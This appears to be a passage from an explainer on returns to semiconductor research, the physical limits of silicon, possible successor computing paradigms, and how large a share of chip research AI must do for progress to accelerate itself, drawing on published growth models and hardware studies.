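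The delay between research and sales also matters. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, when its design must have been largely complete. More than three quarters of the 40 billion dollars was spent after January 2024, too late to contribute much to the first Blackwell chips. A fairer comparison uses Nvidia's research up to each announcement. Between the announcements of the H100 in March 2022 and Blackwell two years later, Nvidia's cumulative research rose about 1.4-fold after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold or 2.1-fold, depending on which H100 price is used, so r is between 1.6 and 2.1. This is about the same as before the boom, so there is no sign that the returns to Nvidia's research had collapsed.

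Some of Nvidia's research money didn't go into chips. Its annual filing describes work on inference software and its own open AI models, and a growing part of its research depends on rented computing. If half of the increase in its budget since 2023 went to such work, its cumulative chip research grew by about 17 percent a year instead of 21. With chips improving by 32 percent a year, r for Nvidia's research is 1.9 instead of 1.5.

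Lower returns for the industry as a whole are harder to rule out. Dividing the observed 24 to 40 percent by 5.7 percent growth in cumulative research gives an r between 4.2 and 7, which is consistent with 5. But the production-cost figures give only 3.9 for Google's TPUs and at most 2.5 for the step from the H100 to the B200. If production cost is the right denominator, returns to 16-bit arithmetic may already be well below 5. However, 16-bit arithmetic leaves out much of what designers were working on, such as faster memory and the links that join 72 chips into one system.

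Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, is the first developed mostly during the boom. Nvidia's cumulative research rose nearly 1.6-fold between January 2024 and January 2026, so even an r of 2 predicts that Rubin will have about 2.4 times the GB200's performance per dollar. Nvidia rates Rubin at about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 1.6 times the GB200's rate. To meet the prediction on that measure, Rubin would have to sell for about 25,000 dollars, a third less than the GB200.

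## Do new computing paradigms reset diminishing returns?

New computing paradigms can reset diminishing returns, but not on any reliable schedule. A computing paradigm is a basic way of building computers, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. Returns to research can jump when a new paradigm overtakes an old one that has stalled. Present silicon logic may have room for a roughly 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, and none of the more radical candidates to replace it is close to mass production for AI. For the next decade, r therefore depends mostly on how quickly returns to silicon research decline.

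### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for a reset in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one slowed down, another took over. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

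The limits on shrinking transistors don't refute this, because Kurzweil himself expected Moore's law to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm. There is also a good economic reason why a successor might appear when the old technology slows. Shalf (2020) points out in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* that specialised hardware struggled to compete while general-purpose chips kept improving exponentially. Once that improvement slows, the alternatives become worth paying for.

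Kurzweil explains the acceleration with a simple model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do. If N is spending on computing and k is a constant, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kNV$$

V grows exponentially if spending is constant, and its growth rate rises if spending grows exponentially. This model is the idea production function with r = 1 and computers in place of researchers. Kurzweil assumed r = 1 rather than estimating it from data on research.

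His forecasts were too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. At its 2023 price, an H100 provided about 3 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second for $1,000, roughly 600 times less. Gaming chips provided several times more computation per dollar, and inflation since 2001 explains a little more of the gap, but most of it remains. Integrated circuits also kept improving after his 2019 deadline, though more slowly, and no sixth paradigm replaced them.

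### Two centuries of prices

A longer and more careful record supports only part of Kurzweil's claim. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the price and performance of about 250 devices with those of a person doing arithmetic by hand. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, but very unevenly.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (continuous) | Main technologies |
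|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relays |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | Transistors, first microprocessors |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | Transistors, microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | Microprocessors |

Rapid progress continued through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. But the earlier changes, from mechanical to electromechanical machines, brought almost no progress, and the estimated 0.6 percent is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nordhaus's test puts the break in the trend at 1944, when electronic computing was beginning, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

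After the war, the speed of progress didn't follow the paradigms closely either. The slowest decade came soon after the first microprocessor, and the fastest came in the middle of the microprocessor era. Kurzweil would expect a new technology to start slowly, but the arrival of transistors in the 1950s didn't speed up progress. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

The two records disagree most about the early twentieth century. Nordhaus's rates imply that costs fell by about 6 percent a year on average between 1910 and 1950, halving every 11 years rather than every three. Nearly all of that fall came between 1945 and 1950, and a single average for the 40 years hides this change, the most important of the period. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data before 1945, so the true average rate may have been higher.

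Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation has fallen rapidly this century, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. They accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, so new hardware did not prevent the slowdown.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus didn't measure research effort, so their curves can't be used to estimate r. Costs could fall faster and faster because returns to research rise, or because the industry hires many more researchers.

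### Overlapping S-curves

Kurzweil describes each paradigm as an S-curve. Progress is slow at first while engineers solve basic problems, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. The curves overlap because a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it years later. A chart of the best computer available each year can look like one smooth exponential, even though every technology in it eventually stalled.

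The same smoothing affects r. Suppose every paradigm allows ten doublings of performance. The first doubling of cumulative research brings six of them, the second brings three, and the third brings one. If a successor is always ready in time, three paradigms produce 30 doublings of performance from nine doublings of research, and the long-run r is 3.3.

That average doesn't match the returns in any actual period. If cumulative research doubles every ten years, an r of 3.3 implies a tenfold improvement over the next decade, but the actual improvement is 64-fold at the start of a paradigm and twofold at the end. If each new paradigm arrives ten years late, r is zero for one decade in four and averages 2.5 over the long run.

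A new technology can improve quickly because people have done so little research on it. Suppose companies have spent $10 billion on a new device that gives 1 percent of silicon's performance per dollar. If its r is 3 and silicon has stopped improving, the device needs about 2.2 doublings of its research total to catch up, which would take another $36 billion. Doubling the existing chip industry's research total just once would take about $1,500 billion.

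Nobody knows the new device's r in advance. Lists of past paradigms include only those that succeeded, so they make the next success look more certain than it is. IBM, for example, worked for years on superconducting computers before giving up in 1983.

All the published values of r for chips come from the era of integrated circuits, which included many smaller S-curves. Engineers changed the shape of the transistor, adopted EUV lithography and moved AI work to graphics processors, and flash makers got past a limit by stacking cells. An r of about 5 already includes the benefit of such changes, so a forecast that starts from 5 doesn't need to add anything for the next transistor design.

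### How much can silicon still improve?

The lowest limit on the energy use of ordinary computing comes from erasing information. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the output doesn't reveal which of the three went in. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Switching a gate in a modern chip takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, at least 30,000 times as much.

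Chips can't reach the limit, because thermal noise would then keep flipping their bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the minimum energy for a reliable switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. (CMOS is the standard type of silicon logic.) They estimate that one 4-bit operation needs at least 30 to 3,000 switches.

Wires are a bigger obstacle than switches. Each switch must also charge a wire, which takes energy that depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Thinner wires need about as much energy per unit of length as thick ones. An H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, and charging and discharging that length at 0.7 volts takes about 2 × 10^-17 joules, or 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Engineers can shorten the wires by packing transistors more tightly, but the industry roadmap that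 Ho and colleagues cite expects the spacing between gates to fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. They can also lower the voltage, until leakage and errors cancel the saving.

Combining these ranges, Ho and colleagues estimate a maximum of about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which puts the 16-bit limit at 207 times the efficiency of an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Actual chips become less than 16 times as efficient when they use 4 bits instead of 16. A GB300, at 1,400 watts, does about 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, so 4-bit efficiency may still be able to improve more than 400-fold.

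If efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, chips will reach the limit of 207 times the H100's efficiency by about 2038, but r should decline before then. For software, the *Takeoff speeds report* discusses whether r falls to zero steadily with every tenfold improvement or only during the last one. The table applies both versions to energy efficiency, with an initial r of 5 and the same 207-fold limit. Each entry is the number of times efficiency doubles during the given doubling of research.

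| Doubling of cumulative research | r falls steadily | r falls mainly near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Second | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.0 |

At the historical pace of one doubling every 13 years, the first row would last until the mid-2030s, and r would average about 4 or 5. Under either version, the third doubling of research brings at most one doubling of efficiency.

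Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and energy efficiency improved 207-fold, the same work would still need about $14.50 of electricity, so total cost could fall only about 2,300-fold. *GATE*'s default assumption of a 100,000-fold gain is possible for the purchase price of chips, but not for the total cost of buying and running them unless electricity also gets much cheaper.

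Other estimates of the room left are broadly similar. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that about a 100-fold improvement is possible within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold if chips approach the Landauer limit. New paradigms might therefore add about 13 doublings. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives a more pessimistic timeline. It assumes that transistors stop shrinking at roughly the size of a silicon atom and forecasts that GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B200 already does about 0.8 × 10^14, although its designers put most of their effort into lower precision.

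### What could take over?

Shalf expected improvements from finer lithography to flatten by 2025. That was slightly too early, since TSMC's 2nm process still added about 15 percent to density. He was more concerned about the lack of a replacement. He and a colleague had surveyed the candidates and found no obvious successor that anyone had demonstrated in a laboratory. Because a new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory to the factory, he concluded that the industry was already a decade late.

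Theis and Wong (2017), in *The End of Moore's Law*, also saw miniaturisation coming to an end, but called it a new beginning. According to the summary by their publisher, the IEEE Computer Society, research moves to new devices, new ways of integrating them and new computer architectures. Research has since moved in these directions, but progress so far has come mainly from integration and architecture.

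Specialised low-precision processors are the only alternative already in mass production. Shalf thought specialisation was the most practical route for the 2020s, but he described the gain from graphics processors as a one-time jump rather than a new exponential path. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that an H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier circuit would need, even if only a third of the chip is used for 16-bit work. Removing everything but the multipliers would gain about three doublings, but the chip could then do little besides multiply.

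Stacked transistors are probably next, and they continue the present paradigm more than they replace it. Ordinary logic places two complementary types of transistor side by side, while stacked designs put one on top of the other. TSMC showed a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, built this way in 2024, and the Belgian research centre imec expects production in the early 2030s. Stacking two transistors can at most double density, and it makes heat harder to remove.

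Light is already useful for moving data. Shalf gives a capacity of 1 to 10 terabits per second for an optical fibre, compared with 0.054 for a copper wire, and Nvidia now sells network switches with optical connections built into the package. Calculating with light is much less advanced. In 2025 Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran several standard AI models. It did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 80 watts, which is 0.8 trillion per joule, while an H100 does 1.4 trillion per joule. The light used only about 2 of the 80 watts, and the electronics around it used the rest.

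Analogue in-memory computing avoids moving data by storing a model's weights as electrical conductances and multiplying inside the memory. IBM reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule in 2023, slightly better than a GB300 at 4 bits. But the operations are noisy, and IBM needed five chips for a speech model with 45 million weights. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would take about 11,000 chips.

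Superconducting circuits lose very little energy when they switch. In 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a small processor that used 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switching event at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Removing a joule of heat at that temperature takes around 1,000 joules of electricity, so the total energy including cooling is about 10^-18 joules per switching event, still far less than silicon uses. But the processor had only a little over 20,000 switching elements, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

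*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way to go below the Landauer limit, which it could do in principle. Reversible circuits never erase information, and they recover the energy in their wires instead of turning it into heat. To do this they must switch gradually, and switching half as fast roughly halves the energy lost. With the H100's costs, halving the speed would save half of the $3,000 electricity bill but require a second $30,000 chip to do the same work, so each calculation would cost 86 percent more. Reversible chips will make economic sense only if hardware becomes much cheaper relative to electricity. The start-up Vaire Computing tested a prototype in 2025 that recovered part of the energy in a small circuit.

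These results favour Shalf's view for the next decade. The technologies nearest to production offer a few doublings at most, and those that could offer many more are far from matching silicon in size or cost. Over several decades the case for a reset is stronger, because there are many candidates and only one has to succeed. The *Takeoff speeds report* leaves open whether optical or quantum computing could become practical on that timescale. Quantum computers suit only certain problems, so Shalf doubts that they will replace digital ones.

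### Could AI researchers bring a successor sooner?

The time a new technology takes to reach production varies widely. EUV lithography took 33 years from early images to mass production. Stacked flash took about six, from Toshiba's first presentation in 2007 to Samsung's first product in 2013. Other devices were delayed partly because ordinary silicon kept improving, which gave companies little reason to invest in anything else.

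AI could shorten the thinking and simulation parts of the process. Shalf's laboratory was building linked models, at scales from about 100 atoms to a whole processor, so that researchers could judge a new material by its effect on real applications before anyone made the device. AI could also investigate dozens of candidates at once, whereas companies now fund a few.

Research done with AI would still have to wait for experiments and equipment. A hypothetical new device needs ten years: four of analysis and design, three of test wafers, and three of building tools and preparing a factory. If AI does the analysis and design ten times faster, the total falls only to 6.4 years. If better predictions also halve the number of test wafers, the total falls to 4.9 years.

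Faster research would also use up silicon's remaining improvements sooner. If AI raised annual chip research tenfold and kept it there, cumulative research would double twice in five or six years instead of in about 26. On the assumptions in the table above, r for silicon's energy efficiency would by then have fallen to about 1. Experiments would slow work on silicon too, but less than work on its successor, because silicon's factories and tools already exist. A large increase in chip research by AI could therefore make a gap between paradigms more likely, with silicon nearly exhausted before its successor is ready.

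## How high must returns be for AI chip research to speed itself up?

Returns to research effort (r) must be higher than 1 divided by the share of chip research that AI does. If AI does all of it, an r above 1 is enough. If AI does a fifth, r has to be above 5, which is roughly its historical value. This rule assumes that extra AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of human ones. If some tasks still need people, the feedback loop stalls unless AI keeps taking over more of those tasks. The loop may also be slow even when r passes the threshold. If r is only just above it, runaway growth could be more than a century away.

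### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that the number of AI chips doing research and the number of human researchers both stay fixed, so that only the quality of the chips changes. Let C be cumulative research effort, A chip performance and S the research effort of the current year. By the definition of r, and leaving out constants,

$$A = C^{r}$$

Chips that are twice as good run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does a share f of chip research and people do the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, research effort is

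$$S = A^{f} = C^{rf}$$

This year's effort is also what adds to the cumulative total, so the total grows at the rate

$$\frac{S}{C} = C^{\,rf-1}$$

This growth rate rises as research accumulates if r × f is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and falls if it is below 1. Chips improve r times as fast as cumulative effort grows, so each doubling of chip performance takes less time than the last if and only if r × f is above 1.

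With an r of 5, chips become 32 times as good when cumulative effort doubles. If f is 0.2, the better chips double the rate of research. The next doubling of cumulative effort needs twice as much research, so it takes as long as the last one. If f is 0.6, the rate of research rises eightfold and the next doubling takes a quarter as long as the last. Each doubling of chip performance then takes 24 percent less time than the one before.

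Davidson and colleagues cut r from 5 to 3 in their Forethought note, which in effect sets f at 0.6. They also assume that each doubling of chip performance brings two doublings of AI work. This changes the condition to 2 × r × f > 1, so at an r of 5, AI would need to do only a little over a tenth of chip research.

The duplication parameter λ doesn't affect the threshold. With duplication, the growth rate of chip performance is proportional to A raised to the power λf − β. The growth rate rises if λf > β, which is the same as r × f > 1 because r = λ/β.

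### Adding the rest of the economy

AI researchers also become more numerous when software improves or when a richer economy buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include these effects in their 2026 growth model. A simplified version of their condition for explosive growth is

$$f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + \frac{r_G}{\ell} f_G > 1$$

The four values of f are the shares of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (G). The labour share ℓ is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 0.6. Each term is the further percentage growth in AI work that a 1 percent increase in AI work causes through one part of the economy. In production, for example, 1 percent more AI work eventually raises output by f percent, and the economy can then buy f percent more chips. General research has a larger effect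 than its returns alone would produce, because higher productivity leads companies to invest in more machines, which raises output again.

With returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, the condition becomes

$$f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_G > 1$$

This reproduces the paper's thresholds, shown in the first column of the table. The other two columns use the same formula with lower returns to chip research.

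| Where AI does the tasks | r = 5 | r = 2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Chip and software research | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 22% | 28% |

When r is 5, the result depends mostly on chip research. Automating everything else as well only lowers the share of work AI must do for progress to accelerate from 20 to 13 percent. When r is 1, chip research can't accelerate on its own, because AI would have to do more than all of it. The loop as a whole can still accelerate once AI does 28 percent of the work everywhere.

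The weights in the full model may differ somewhat from these. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production. The simplified formula gives five times.

AI can greatly speed up growth before the economy reaches the threshold for explosive growth. According to the column, automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector doubles the long-run growth rate of output, and automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. AI can also greatly speed up chip progress before the chip loop alone reaches its own threshold. If the number of human chip researchers keeps growing by 6.8 percent a year and r is 5, chips improve at a continuous rate of 34 percent a year without AI. If AI does 10 percent of the research, the rate settles at 61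 percent. At 15 percent it settles at 116 percent, and at 20 percent it keeps rising without settling.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulate how long output takes to become infinite. It takes 16 years if AI does 15 percent of tasks, and nine years if it does 20 percent. (The paper's main text swaps the two times, but its figure caption has them in this order, and more automation should shorten the time.) In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. That result is weak evidence about chips, because software research contributes 1.0 to the sum in the formula and chip research only 0.25.

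The equations produce infinite output at a finite date. This is not a forecast, because something outside the model, such as a physical limit, has to slow growth before then.

Some spending on chips only replaces worn-out ones, but this doesn't change the threshold. The paper's argument uses a mathematical condition for when growth becomes infinite in finite time. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an AI model, with an elegant proof of this condition.

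Chip research is unusual because it can pass the threshold alone. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, and that automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone. With economy-wide returns of about 0.32, general research would stay below the threshold even if AI did all of it.

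### When some tasks still need people

The thresholds of 13 to 20 percent depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit how fast research can go. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Similarly, a chip company might simulate a million transistor designs overnight and still have to wait for engineers to choose which ones to build.

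Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive how much output could rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share f of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output can rise at most by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

They apply this to the whole economy. Cognitive work that a computer could in principle do makes up perhaps a third of US output. With σ = 0.3, AI that was infinitely productive at all of this work would raise output by only 18 percent.

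The same formula limits research effort in chips:

| Share of chip research that AI does | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1-fold | 1.25-fold | 2-fold | No limit |
| 60% | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | No limit |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | No limit |
| 99% | 7-fold | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold | No limit |

If r is 5 and σ is 1, a share of 20 percent is exactly enough to reach the threshold. If σ is 0.3, the same share could not raise research effort by more than about 10 percent, however good the chips became.

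If σ is below 1 and AI never takes on new tasks, the loop can accelerate for a while but must eventually stop accelerating. As AI work becomes abundant, its share of the value of research falls, and acceleration ends when r times that share drops to 1. Suppose r is 5 and AI's share starts at 60 percent. If σ is 0.75, the middle of the range that Growiec and colleagues estimated for researchers and equipment, acceleration lasts until chips are 216 times as good as at the start. If σ is 0.3, it ends when they are only 2.2 times as good.

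The larger figure is about how much Ho and colleagues estimate silicon's energy efficiency can still improve. So at σ = 0.75, physical limits might stop the loop before a shortage of human work did. At σ = 0.3, the shortage of human work would limit the loop almost immediately.

### How strong is the evidence for weak links?

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and use σ = 0.3. They base this value on studies of how easily companies substitute machines for workers. The average estimate in one review is 0.3, and more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Companies can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper bounds on σ.

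They also point to computers' share of US income, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the AI boom. AI may also turn computing into a substitute for work that earlier computers couldn't do.

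Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates suggest how much weak links have mattered. They estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth in the American private sector from 1950 to 2023 would not have occurred if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. On their account, most growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

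The estimate depends heavily on how fast automation happened, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far companies had automated them in different years. If automation happened at half the estimated rate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which would leave little of the 87 percent.

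The result is also much weaker for the sector closest to chips. In computers and electronics, productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, and freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least a fifth of that growth. Much of the rest probably came from better products, which chip research provides. But these figures describe how companies made computers, so they don't measure how well AI could replace people in designing them.

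None of this evidence measures σ for chip research. The estimates from factories and the whole economy suggest it is below 1, so the 20 percent threshold is too optimistic if AI's share of tasks stays fixed. They don't settle whether σ is nearer 0.3 or 0.75, and the two values give very different results.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important and say their 13 percent figure excludes them. They argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because each newly automated task removes a weak link and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks.

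How fast is fast enough? In a simple version with equally important tasks, AI's share of the value of research stays constant if AI takes over at least a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, where

$$x = f(1-\sigma)g$$

Here f is the share of tasks that AI already does and g is the growth rate of the AI workforce. At this speed, research effort grows f times as fast as the AI workforce, as it did with σ = 1, and the r × f threshold applies again.

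Suppose the AI workforce grows by 40 percent a year. If AI does a fifth of chip research, it has to take over 5.6 percent of the remaining human tasks each year at σ = 0.3, or 2 percent at σ = 0.75. If AI does 60 percent of the research, the required rates are 17 and 6 percent.

For comparison, Jones and Tonetti's two simulations start with automation rates of 1.7 percent a year, based on the private sector, and 4 percent, based on the computer industry. Automation at historical speeds would therefore be enough only if σ is fairly high and AI does a small share of the research. The required rate also rises as the loop accelerates. With σ = 0.3, if the AI workforce grew at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year and AI did 60 percent of the tasks, AI would have to automate 42 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

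AI may well take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, because a single new model can learn many kinds of cognitive work at once, whereas a combine harvester replaced only farm labour. Chip research also doesn't involve some of the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as running kindergarten classes and caring for patients with dementia, which Jones and Tonetti suggest people will keep doing for decades. The physical work in chip research, such as running test wafers, is a more serious obstacle to automation.

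The two sides disagree more about when growth can explode than about whether it can. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces more ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. This feedback eventually overcomes the weak links unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

When they base the simulation on the private sector, American incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to happen earlier than even this faster scenario allows. The post gives the scenario's growth in 2040 as 13 percent,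 while the March 2026 version of the paper gives a provisional figure of 9.6 percent.

### Passing the threshold doesn't determine the speed

The threshold determines whether each doubling takes less time than the last, but not how long the first one takes. The table shows how long chips would take to improve if r stayed at 5 and tasks had an elasticity of substitution of 1. It also assumes that cumulative research initially grows 5.4 percent a year, the rate in the *Takeoff speeds report*, and that better chips come into use immediately.

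| AI's share of chip research | r × f | First doubling of performance | 1,000-fold improvement | Performance becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.8 years | 55 years | Never |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.6 years | 26 years | Never |
| 22% | 1.1 | 2.6 years | 24 years | 185 years |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.4 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| 60% | 3.0 | 2.2 years | 8.7 years | 9.3 years |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

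Crossing the threshold changes very little by itself. An industry in which AI does 22 percent of the research reaches a 1,000-fold improvement only two years earlier than one in which it does 20 percent. The first doubling takes between two and three years in every row, so it would be hard to tell early on whether the feedback loop was going to run away. The last two columns assume that r never falls, although current silicon probably can't improve 1,000-fold.

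The starting amount of research matters as much as the exponents. If AI raised research effort tenfold on the first day and λ was 1, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. But if extra researchers duplicate much of one another's work, the loop is slower. With λ = 0.4, the same r of 5 and a 60 percent share, performance would take 23 years instead of nine to become infinite.

Bottlenecks can slow the loop far more than this. Jones and Tonetti's measure of total feedback in their model also has a threshold of 1. In the computer-industry simulation it is about 2, well into the explosive range, yet growth takes about 40 years to run away because AI has to remove the weak links one after another. Low returns aren't the main reason for the delay, since the simulation's values imply that each doubling of research effort eventually doubles machines' productivity about 3.3 times, not far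 below the r of 5 for chips.

Each trip around the loop also takes a minimum time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and discusses an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI did all the work behind Moore's law and the first doubling of computing speed took two years, the faster researchers would need one year for the second doubling and six months for the third. Speed would become infinite after four years. Solomonoff's example assumes that doublings don't get harder. If r is 5, each doubling needs about 15 percent more research than the last, and speed would become infinite after 4.7 years instead of four.

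But even very fast researchers need time to turn a design into a working chip. Growth can still be faster than exponential despite this delay, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that performance can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which it judges highly unlikely.

Suppose AI does all chip research, r is 5, and researchers can use better chips only once a year. Performance is then 4.8 times its starting level after four years, 11 times after five, 57 times after six and about 4,200 times after seven. The yearly delay keeps performance finite but postpones the most dramatic growth by only two or three years. In practice, companies also need several years to replace existing chips, which slows the feedback loop further.

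### The chance of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues put the probability that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself at "very roughly" 65 percent. They give about 50 percent for the software loop alone and 75 percent for the two together. Adding chip production raises their estimate to 90 percent.

The 65 percent chance of acceleration is lower than their central estimate of r might suggest. An r of 4 is far above the threshold, so a 35 percent chance of no acceleration allows for a large error in the estimate. They mention two ways several loops could fail together. Extra computing power might not produce much extra intelligence, or extra intelligence might not help much because research already depends on things other than thinking.

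The estimate that the software and chip loops together have only a 75 percent chance of accelerating implies that the same problems would often stop both. If the loops failed independently, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be about 82 percent. The chance for the combined loop should be even higher, because two loops that are each too weak can pass the threshold together.

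These probabilities apply only if AI has already automated all the work of improving AI. They don't include the chance that this never happens, or happens only after decades of partial automation. If AI could do only half of chip research, an r of 4 would give a product of 2, still above the threshold, but an r of 1.5 would no longer be enough.

The 65 percent figure also excludes regulation and cultural constraints, which Davidson and colleagues say would lower the chance of acceleration. They count a loop as accelerating if each advance in capability comes sooner than the last, even if the first takes many years. They also expect any acceleration to end when r falls below 1 near physical limits, so a loop could meet their definition and still stop accelerating after a few doublings.

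## How much of chip research can AI do?

As of late 2026, AI does perhaps a tenth of chip research, weighted by value, nearly all of it in chip design. If AI did all the thinking in the industry, its share would be about half, because the rest of the research budget pays for things like wafers, equipment and computing. Both figures are rough. Chip companies rarely publish how much work AI does for them, and most published gains are for one step of the design process rather than for a finished chip.

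### The tasks in chip research

Design work happens mostly on computers, while manufacturing research mostly needs a factory. Nobody has published a breakdown of how chip researchers spend their time, so the percentages below are guesses. "Thinking" includes simulation.

| Task | What it involves | Thinking | Waiting for wafers, measurements and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the chip's processors, memory and connections | 95% | 5% |
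| Logic design | Describing the circuits in code | 95% | 5% |
| Verification | Searching for bugs, mostly in simulation | 90% | 10% |
| Physical layout | Placing circuits and wires so that signals arrive on time | 90% | 10% |
| Tool design | Designing factory machines and building prototypes | 50% | 50% |
| Yield work | Finding and removing the causes of defects | 40% | 60% |
| Process development | Finding a sequence of manufacturing steps that works | 30% | 70% |
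| Materials | Finding and testing new metals, insulators and coatings | 30% | 70% |

Verification is the most expensive design task because a company can't fix a faulty chip with a software update. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites estimates that verification accounts for more than half of design spending.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

AlphaChip is a Google system for physical layout, published in *Nature* in 2021. It places a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, on a grid one at a time. Each finished layout is scored on wire length and crowding, and over many attempts the system learns which placements score well. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip laid out more of the chip in each of three TPU generations, and that its layouts had shorter wires on average than those by Google's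 engineers. But wire length measures only one design step, so it is weak evidence of how much faster or cheaper the finished TPUs became.

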